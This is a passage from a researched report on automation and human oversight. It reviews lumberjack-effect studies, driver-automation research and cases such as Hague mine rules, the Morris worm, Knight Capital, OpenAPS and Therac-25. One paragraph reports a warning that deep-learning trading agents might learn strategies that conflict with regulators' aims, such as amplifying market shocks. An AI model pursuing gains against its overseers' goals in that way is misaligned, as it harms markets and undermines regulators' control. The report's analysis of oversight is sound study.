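The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. A p value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if automation made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p value is below .05. These p values are one-sided, which means they count only results in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test, which counts results in both directions, would double them to about .06 for manual recovery and .10 for awareness. The workload result is weaker than it appears in the table, because the published test statistic, −1.284 for 12 experiments, corresponds to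 a one-sided p value of about .11.

Comparing results within experiments gives the trade-off better support. Nine experiments measured both routine performance and recovery. Tau was higher for routine performance than for recovery in eight, and zero for both in the ninth.

Ranks leave out the size of an effect, though. Taking an extra second to find a fault counts the same as taking an extra ten minutes if both differences are statistically significant. Designers need the size because they have to weigh a frequent benefit against a rare loss. Suppose automation saves an operator 10 minutes a shift and fails once in 1,000 shifts. It saves 10,000 minutes between failures, so it is worth having if poor recovery loses an hour of production, but probably not if poor recovery lets a plant explode.

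The meta-analysis also casts doubt on Endsley and Kiris's compromise, because it found no degree of automation below which people gained the benefits without any risk to recovery. On the graph of autonomy against oversight, the frontier would then slope downward all the way, without the flat stretch that Shneiderman's phone camera suggests. However, ranks cannot establish the shape of a curve, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the trade-off is linear.

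### When the machine chooses the action

The researchers also looked for the point at which the drawbacks become serious. They placed it between the first two of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages, which concern information, and the last two, which concern action. A hospital program that produces a diagnosis passes this point when it also recommends a treatment.

Six of the experiments compared systems on both sides of the boundary. In these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90, almost a complete reversal, for manual recovery. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when the machine takes over some or all of the choice.

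Their explanation draws on the *generation effect*, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. An operator who has to choose each action must keep checking the state of the plant. An operator who only receives recommendations can accept them without understanding the plant's state, and then lacks that understanding when the recommendations stop.

If this explanation is right, an approval step may not protect a supervisor's skills. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person can refuse any action, but the computer chooses which action to propose. A designer who wants the person to be able to take over might do better to have the computer present the evidence and let the person choose.

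But the figure of −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure manual recovery. The two taus were −.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The close agreement between the results is encouraging, but other laboratories would need to get similar results before designers could treat the boundary as a general law.

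### Students and professionals

Most of the evidence comes from students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments in the meta-analysis that used other participants in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. In two, military personnel controlled simulated drones. One of the others used air traffic controllers, and the other used airline pilots.

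The average tau for routine performance is about .05 in these four experiments, compared with .66 in the other twelve that measured it. The pilots did better with more automation, one group of military personnel did worse, and the other two experiments found no significant difference. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of those three found an effect. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual recovery, and its tau was zero.

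So the meta-analysis contains almost no direct evidence that automation harms recovery among professionals, and no good evidence of the opposite. One of the drone experiments had six participants and the other had three in each condition. In Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), the 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14). The ranking method counts a trend like that as a tie, the same as a finding of no difference.

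Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that real systems can be ranked from less to more automated. They cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had based policies on a simple hierarchy of automation levels. Several of the airlines later gave up the hierarchy because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. The experiments compared conditions that are easy to rank, so their results are hard to apply to a cockpit in which one function has become more automatic and another less.

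### The dispute over a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect among licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. Eight crews of three worked through the plant's procedures with a computerised system. Each crew used it in four conditions, from manual to highly automated.

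The crews began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure. The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then triggered the relief system, and an automatic shutdown of the reactor later triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

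Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on how the crews handled the failure or on their workload. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

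Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the broken valve was part of the plant, and the system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The effect concerns a support system that stops or gives wrong advice. One that still works might well help people deal with a broken valve.

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures. The earlier article by Jamieson and Skraaning suggests that this distinction was unclear. In a table of results, they listed what appears to be the same experiment, with four degrees of procedure automation and the same effect on awareness, as finding no effect on performance under routine work.

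The improvement in awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings might also reflect general knowledge of the plant, but this alone would not explain why they improved with automation, since the same crews worked in every condition.

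The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight because they directly addressed the research question. They also argued that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two further scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This answers the criticism about sample size well, though the analysis could have missed a smaller effect. They also objected that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness, including error counts.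 They have also suggested that operators may rate new automation badly because it is unfamiliar or they dislike it.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had never settled what counts as an automation failure, and they used three aviation events to show that a narrow definition leaves out too much. For instance, a broken sensor can feed false readings to an autopilot that then does what its programmers intended. The pilot still faces a machine that is doing the wrong thing, whichever part caused it.

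Operators do have to deal with both kinds of failure, but the two can test different abilities. With the stuck valve, the procedure system stopped because a condition for the next step was not met, which gave the crew a clue that something was wrong. A system that continues on false readings gives no such clue. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trained crews can use more automation without becoming worse at handling one kind of fault in the plant, but weak evidence about whether they would catch the automation's own mistakes, which is a large part of overseeing an autonomous machine. Wickens and colleagues also described the effect's relevance to complex real work as an open question.

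### Drivers with partial automation

Far more people supervise cars than nuclear plants, and most have no professional training for it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators. All the studies compared manual driving with SAE Level 2 automation, which the driver must still supervise constantly.

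Drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly with the automation on or off. With it on, however, they were more likely to look away from the road and to do something else, such as use a phone. These drivers decided for themselves how to use the attention that autonomy frees, whereas the fan-out model assumes that the company decides.

Findings vary a good deal between individual studies. Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year and found that they looked away from the road more often and for longer in total when the automation was on. Dunn and colleagues (2021) followed two groups for at least a year. The 30 drivers in one group spent more time looking away from the road when using automation, but the 120 in the other did not.

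Looking away delays when a driver can notice a fault (*n* in the comparison of times drawn from Wiener's argument). At 108 km/h a car travels 30 metres a second, so a two-second glance at a screen can add 60 metres to the distance it covers before the driver sees a problem. Whether this causes a crash depends on when the driver looks away, and a driver who looks at a phone only on an empty road may add little risk.

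Some studies tested more directly whether drivers anticipate danger. Samuel and colleagues (2020) had 36 people aged 18 to 25 drive a simulator for 12 minutes, some manually and others with partial automation. Eye movements showed no difference between the two groups in how well they anticipated hazards. In another simulator study, by He and colleagues (2022), drivers with automation spent more time looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do. Automation can therefore free drivers to attend to the road as well as to their phones, at least during a short drive in a simulator.

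Drivers using automation seem to become less attentive on longer drives. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 48 people for an hour in a simulator and found that they responded more slowly to a signal when using automation, but only after 40 minutes. Miller and Boyle (2019) had 48 people drive for 40 minutes on each of three days. Drivers with automation took longer glances away from the road towards the end of the drive, while those driving manually did not.

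Experience may also make drivers more willing to do other things while the automation is on. In a road study of 32 drivers, Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found no overall increase in side activities with automation, but drivers who were used to it did more of them. Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) found that, among 23 drivers, those with experience of partial automation spent longer looking at an additional task when the automation was on. Drivers chose whether to gain this experience, so people who like to do other things at the wheel may simply be keener on automation. But if experience does have this effect, an experiment with beginners will overestimate how well people supervise once they are used to automation.

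A driver's own impression of workload can also be misleading. Stapel and colleagues (2019) had 16 people drive on real roads while responding to a signal. The drivers responded more slowly with automation, which usually indicates a higher workload, yet those with experience of the system felt that their workload was lower. This is a reason for caution about the nuclear operators' ratings, although operators who report trouble may be wrong for different reasons than drivers who report ease.

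Vasta and Biondi left out studies that examined only the moment of taking over from the car. Their results therefore show whether drivers are watching, but not how well they steer and brake once they notice a problem. An attentive driver may be out of practice and respond badly, while a loud alarm may still get an inattentive driver to brake in time.

### Practice, training and rare failures

Researchers have to cause failures in laboratory experiments because real ones can be too rare to wait for. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours, seeing one failure would take about 5,000 two-hour sessions. Researchers often cause several failures in one session. People tend to handle the first failure worst and then watch for the next, so an average over many failures can make supervisors seem more alert than they would be after a year without failures. Each of the nuclear crews faced a stuck valve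 in all four conditions, which may have made it less surprising. The crews still differed widely in whether and when they thought of using the block valve.

Short sessions can also exaggerate the problem. A student who learned a task that morning has fewer skills to fall back on when the computer stops than a pilot with 5,000 hours of manual flying. The pilot's skills may fade over years of automated flight, as Bainbridge predicted, but a two-hour session cannot show this. Researchers could test that prediction by assigning similar professionals to different amounts of manual practice and following them for several years. The year-long driving studies recorded where people looked, but did not test their skill at taking over in this way.

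None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let people practise with failing automation beforehand, although Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had found that such practice changes how people use an automated aid. The experiments therefore show how more automation affects supervisors who lack one of the obvious remedies. They support the claim that automation can cause worse recovery, but they do not show that the trade-off is inherent, because other designs or training programmes might produce a different result.

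Better displays might help too. Reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) and Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) found that people can gain awareness, and recover better from failures, when a machine shows its goals and the reasons for its advice. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off, but it had too few experiments to rule out an effect. Even if a clearer display improves recovery, researchers would have to test it at different degrees of automation to find out whether the trade-off remains.

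Most experiments also test one person alone. A real control room has colleagues, alarms, written procedures and a supervisor who may notice what the operator missed. These checks can make up for one person's inattention, but they can also fail together if everyone relies on the same screen. The nuclear experiment, with its crews and plant procedures, came closer to this setting than the student studies. Researchers could test professional supervision more fairly in a similar simulator by having the procedure system occasionally give wrong advice, comparing crews who had practised for such errors with crews who had not, and measuring routine work as well as recovery.

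## Cases in which automation ran before oversight existed

Laboratory experiments begin with a supervisor in place, but in practice people have often put a machine to work first and arranged its supervision later, usually after an accident. The histories of these machines can show which part of oversight was missing, whether anyone could have supplied it at the time, and how long people took to supply it.

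### Naval contact mines

A moored contact mine is an explosive charge in a floating case, anchored just below the surface. In a common early twentieth-century design, soft metal horns stuck out of the case. A passing hull bent a horn and broke a glass tube of acid inside it, and the acid activated a battery that fired the charge. The crew that laid the mine could be hundreds of miles away by then, and a fishing boat could set it off as easily as a battleship.

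Russia used contact mines in the Baltic as early as the 1850s. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters around Port Arthur in north-east China, and in April and May 1904 mines sank Russia's flagship and two Japanese battleships. Other mines broke loose and drifted, still armed, into the paths of civilian ships. The navies had no way to switch these mines off and no treaty on mines to follow. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegation estimated that mines left over from the war had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

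The conference produced the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII. Delegates signed it on 18 October 1907, and it came into force on 26 January 1910. Its first article, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, sets three requirements:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
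- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

These rules require built-in control for a machine that nobody can reach. An anchored mine can meet this requirement with a switch that the pull of the cable holds closed. When the cable snaps, the switch opens and the battery can no longer fire the charge. Nobody has to notice the break, decide what to do or send a command, so slow human reactions do not matter. The one-hour limit also restricts how far a mine can drift while it is still dangerous. A current of 2 knots carries it 2 nautical miles in an hour but 48 in a day.

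Like the cap on the warehouse manager's orders, the limit works because people set it in advance. It gives them no information about the mine and no way to undo an explosion, and a mine can still sink a passenger ship within the hour the limit allows.

The convention had several loopholes. Article 3 only required countries to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, so a mine could stay dangerous for as long as its cable held. Countries had to announce danger zones only when military needs allowed. Article 2 banned laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping, so a navy could comply by claiming one other purpose. Under Article 6, countries whose mines did not meet the standard had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

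Article 7 was the most damaging because it released every country in a war from the convention if any one of them had not joined. Neither Russia, which had laid many of the mines at Port Arthur, nor China appears among the signatories in the US proclamation of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*. A later legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without contact. But the same history concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that countries accept as binding.

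### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a type of program known as a worm onto the early Internet. It copied itself from computer to computer without further instructions from Morris, getting in through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords.

Morris did not want many copies on one machine, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. But he expected administrators to defend their machines by faking a "yes". According to a 1991 US appeals court ruling, he therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. A computer that answered "yes" 70 times would run about ten extra copies. Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would revisit the same machines, and many of them slowed to a standstill.

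Each site had its own administrators, but nobody was responsible for responding across the whole network. Morris had not included a command to recall the worm. That night he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Some administrators disconnected their computers to protect them, which also cut off e-mails explaining how to repair them. University programmers took the worm apart and circulated fixes within about a day. In 1989 the US General Accounting Office gave a rough estimate of up to 6,000 infected computers.

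Later in November 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, giving administrators one place to report an attack and get advice they could trust. The centre helped people notice a problem and work out what to do faster, but it could not recall a worm either. The Hague rule, by contrast, removed the need for anyone to respond. Morris could have taken the same approach by writing the worm to delete itself after a few hours.

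### The first circuit breakers and the flash crash

In the 1980s many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more stock-index futures as prices fell, in amounts calculated by a computer model. Futures are contracts to trade at an agreed price on a later date. The strategy could limit one investor's losses, but when many investors followed it at once, their sales pushed prices lower, which triggered more sales. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

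Share prices also fell heavily in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance, so it was not the only cause. But the US stock and futures exchanges had no agreed rule for halting trading together. A presidential task force recommended one in January 1988, and the exchanges introduced the first *circuit breakers* that October, a year after the crash. Trading in New York would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400, to delay further harm while people thought.

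By 2010 programs were trading in fractions of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by the two US market regulators that September. Each minute, the program was designed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and so made the firm's program sell faster.

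The Dow fell by as much as about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because they required a 10% fall. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The exchange's owner disputed that the selling program had caused the crash. Even so, the recovery after the pause suggests that an automatic safeguard can work on machines too fast for people to follow.

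Regulators approved circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010, about five weeks after the flash crash. In November the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the *market access rule*, which requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC had proposed this rule in January, before the crash.

### Knight Capital and a rule already in force

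Brokers had to comply with most of the market access rule from 14 July 2011. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually full account of what happened. Knight accepted this settlement order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. An old part of SMARS, named Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, staff moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so that setting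 started Power Peg on the missed server.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million.

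Speed alone does not explain the failure, although the case resembles Wiener's argument about machines that outrun their supervisors. People had nearly an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9.30 am. From 8.01 am, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

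After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked the account to any control that could stop new orders. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was busy. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no written procedure on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

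The rule required the missing safeguards. A broker needed automatic controls to block duplicate orders and orders that took the firm beyond a preset financial limit. Several findings in the order help explain why the rule had not produced them at Knight:

- Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff mostly listed the controls they already had and checked that these worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.
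- Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its systems used test data in live trading. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.
- The chief executive had to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the rule. The 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice the difference.

The rule left most of the checking to Knight, which reviewed its paperwork more closely than its order router. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, over 14 months after the loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the loss.

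Knight could have prevented the accident without making SMARS less autonomous. The SEC found that a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. An automatic limit on orders could have stopped the buying and selling without a person approving each trade. Knight was therefore well inside the trade-off frontier described earlier.

Programs that learn their own strategies would be harder to check in this way. In a speech in May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents based on deep learning could make markets more brittle if they behaved alike. He said they might also learn to profit in ways that conflict with regulators' aims, such as by amplifying a shock. He recommended extensive testing with many agents in a simulated market, and tight limits on risk and losses in live trading. These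 risks were hypothetical, unlike Knight's failure, which came from ordinary old code that ran as written.

### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little lets glucose rise dangerously, and too much can cause a coma or death. An insulin pump supplies a slow background flow, and the user adds larger doses for meals. By 2014 patients could wear sensors that measured their glucose every five minutes, but no regulator had yet approved a system that used those readings to raise as well as lower the flow of insulin automatically.

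In December 2014, a small group of patients and volunteers connected a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a small computer, and then published the design as OpenAPS. According to OpenAPS (2016), 22 people in their community were using home-built systems by the end of 2015, and 53 by 28 April 2016. On 28 September 2016, about 21 months after the home-built systems began running, Medtronic (2016) announced US approval for what it called the first system of this kind approved anywhere in the world.

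The original OpenAPS program starts with a simple estimate:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (fall per unit of insulin × units still active)

Suppose a user's glucose is 200 mg/dL, two units of insulin are still active and each unit lowers glucose by 40. The program predicts 200 − 80 = 120. If the target is 100, the user needs half a unit more, so the program can raise the background flow by one unit an hour for 30 minutes. It repeats the calculation as new readings arrive.

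No regulator had approved the system, but the OpenAPS reference design explains the limits its designers built in. Each change to the insulin flow is temporary, so if the program stops sending commands, the pump soon returns to the rate the user set with their doctor. This is similar to the Hague rule for unanchored mines, because in both cases the machine's ability to do harm expires unless somebody or something renews it.

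The designers also left meal doses to the user. If a fault repeated the command for a meal dose, it could deliver a lethal amount, whereas repeating a command for the same insulin flow only makes that flow last a little longer. When users give themselves a dose, the program generally does not change the flow until the readings show a need to. Its default settings do not allow extra insulin just because glucose is high, so a new user has to choose to give it more freedom.

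A cap limits the flow of insulin. If the normal rate is one unit an hour all day, the program can never go above three. If a fault kept the flow at that cap for an hour, the user would get two extra units and might need about 20 grams of sugar to offset them, assuming 10 grams per unit. OpenAPS therefore claims that eating can prevent harm from even the worst malfunction. That is reasonable for a person who is awake. Over six hours of sleep, though, the same fault would add 12 units, enough in this example to lower glucose by 480 mg/dL, far more than anyone could survive. The sleeper's safety then depends on an alarm or on a relative watching the readings remotely.

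The best evidence on the benefits came years later from CREATE, a randomised trial that Burnside and colleagues published in 2022. They assigned 44 people to an open-source system based on the OpenAPS program and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Participants were aged 7 to 70. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range after 24 weeks |
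|---|---|---|
| Open-source automated system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor without automation | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The trial is strong evidence that the program improves glucose control, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. With no serious events among 44 people, the true risk over the same period could still be as high as about 7%. The trial also gave participants a modified system and a single type of pump, so it did not test how safely people build their own.

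*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using another open-source system on their own or with community help. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, and its volunteers may have been unusually good at managing their diabetes.

Regulators had reasons to worry about home-built insulin dosing systems. In a May 2019 warning, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose after combining an unauthorised sensor with an unauthorised dosing system. Medtech Insight, in *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019), reproduced the agency's statement that it could not tell whether the sensor or the software was at fault. A home-built system may have no single manufacturer with the duty and the records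 to determine the cause.

The approved device's main trial had 123 participants and compared three months of automatic dosing with only two weeks without it, so the FDA required a further study after the device went on sale. The agency could order that study because one company was responsible for the device, while users of open-source systems relied on volunteers to collect and share evidence.

The number of users grew to about 1,500 in 2019, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. The Austrian position paper *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* gives a later worldwide estimate of about 10,000. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of the open-source Loop program, more than eight years after the first OpenAPS system.

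By then users had moved ahead of regulators again. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes people who no longer tell their system when they eat, although no regulator has cleared a commercial system for this use. In preliminary results from one randomised trial, time in range was 66% for people who stopped announcing meals and 69% for those who continued. Dana Lewis, a co-author, helped found OpenAPS, so the review's favourable view of the movement is not wholly independent.

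Early autonomy probably did more good than harm here, partly because the people at risk were in charge. They chose the system, could inspect its code, felt the effects of its mistakes and could take over the dosing. The civilian crews near Port Arthur and the administrators whose computers Morris's worm entered had no such choice.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have also written rules before a machine came into wide use. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

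The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves open what is appropriate in each case and does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. Hague Convention VIII applied much the same idea to mines that had broken loose. The directive also requires senior officials to review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

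Even in this case, some of the machines came before the rules. Warships had carried guns that could automatically shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980. The directive exempts some defensive systems of this kind from the senior review if an operator supervises them, and the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is also one country's internal policy, so it does not bind anyone else.

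International rules have taken much longer. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be binding.

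Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a rule that all the others want. A single country could also keep the 1907 mine convention from applying to a war by not joining it.

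WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, cites activists who say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. If so, governments still have some time to agree on rules before most armies have such weapons, but less than they had in 2014.

### How long oversight took

The delays vary from weeks to more than a decade.

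| Starting point | What people put in place | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mines sink ships off Port Arthur, spring 1904 | Hague Convention VIII, signed October 1907 and in force January 1910 | About 3½ years to signature, nearly 6 to entry into force |
| Stock market crash, October 1987 | First coordinated circuit breakers, October 1988 | One year |
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Computer Emergency Response Team, later that month | A few weeks at most |
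| Flash crash, May 2010 | Circuit breakers for individual shares, June 2010 | About 5 weeks |
| Knight Capital's loss, August 2012 | Market access rule, in force since July 2011; first enforcement, October 2013 | Rule about a year early, enforcement over 14 months late |
| First OpenAPS system, December 2014 | First approved commercial system, September 2016 | About 21 months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 | An instrument, possibly non-binding, due by 2028 | About 14 years, if on time |

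The delay depends on which event it is measured from. The delay before the Hague convention was over 50 years if measured from when navies first used contact mines, rather than from when the mines at Port Arthur began to sink ships. The insulin row shows the wait for an approved product, since no disaster had prompted one.

DARPA probably acted so quickly in part because it could set up the response team without anyone else's agreement. The longest delay is in the talks that need consensus among 128 countries. But the remedies also differed in difficulty, and seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations. A short delay doesn't prove that oversight is good either, since Knight failed under a rule that was already in force.

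Histories like these also give a biased picture of how often automation goes wrong. The SEC investigated Knight because it lost $460 million, and lawyers studied the Morris worm because it spread out of control. Nobody writes an official report on a program that runs unattended for ten years without trouble. If 1,000 firms installed similar software and five had a disaster, historians might have detailed accounts of those five and almost nothing on the rest. The insulin systems are a partial exception because their users published their results, but people whose systems worked well may have been more eager to share their data. Case histories can identify a missing safeguard, but estimating how often its absence leads to harm would also require records from machines that caused no harm.

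## Cases in which existing oversight was weakened or left nominal

In the next four cases, somebody was already responsible for checking the machine when it caused harm. Operators ran the radiation machine, pilots flew the airliners, a safety driver sat at the wheel of the test car, and a state agency had staff who could judge fraud claims. In each case, the machine had gained authority or lost a safeguard, and nobody had made sure that these people could still check it.

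### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was no official inquiry into the accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

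The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. For X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which a filter evened out and greatly weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam fired with the wrong equipment in place, the patient would get an enormous dose.

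The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that stopped the beam from firing in an unsafe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of a later model, the Therac-25, and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification for the figure.

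The operator saw messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Many faults only paused the machine, and the operator could press "P" to proceed up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Since these faults almost never hurt anyone, operators learned to press the key.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The machine displayed that it was ready and fired a strong, concentrated beam. The sensors could not measure so much radiation, so the screen showed 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" and the machine fired again while the patient was trying to get up. She could not see or hear him because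 the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later. On 11 April the same fault caused a fatal overdose in another patient at the clinic.

The first dose took less than a second, too little time for any operator to interrupt it. Only a device that acted faster than a person could have protected against it, and AECL had removed that device. An operator with an accurate display and a working intercom might have prevented the second dose.

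The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because it had the same software error as the Therac-25, and people triggered it in the same way. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt, though the circuits were not the only difference between the two machines.

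AECL also had warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Canadian regulator asked it to make dose faults end the treatment, so that operators could no longer press "P". AECL instead reduced the retries allowed from five to three. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that a Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

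The final repairs to the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in 1987 included a sensor that showed the turntable's position and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner say this circuit protected against a wide range of hardware and software faults, including unknown ones. The computer still set up the machine and delivered the treatment, so the repairs restored much of the lost protection without returning the work to the operator. In a later retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in modern systems, which makes those backups less independent than they look.

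### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

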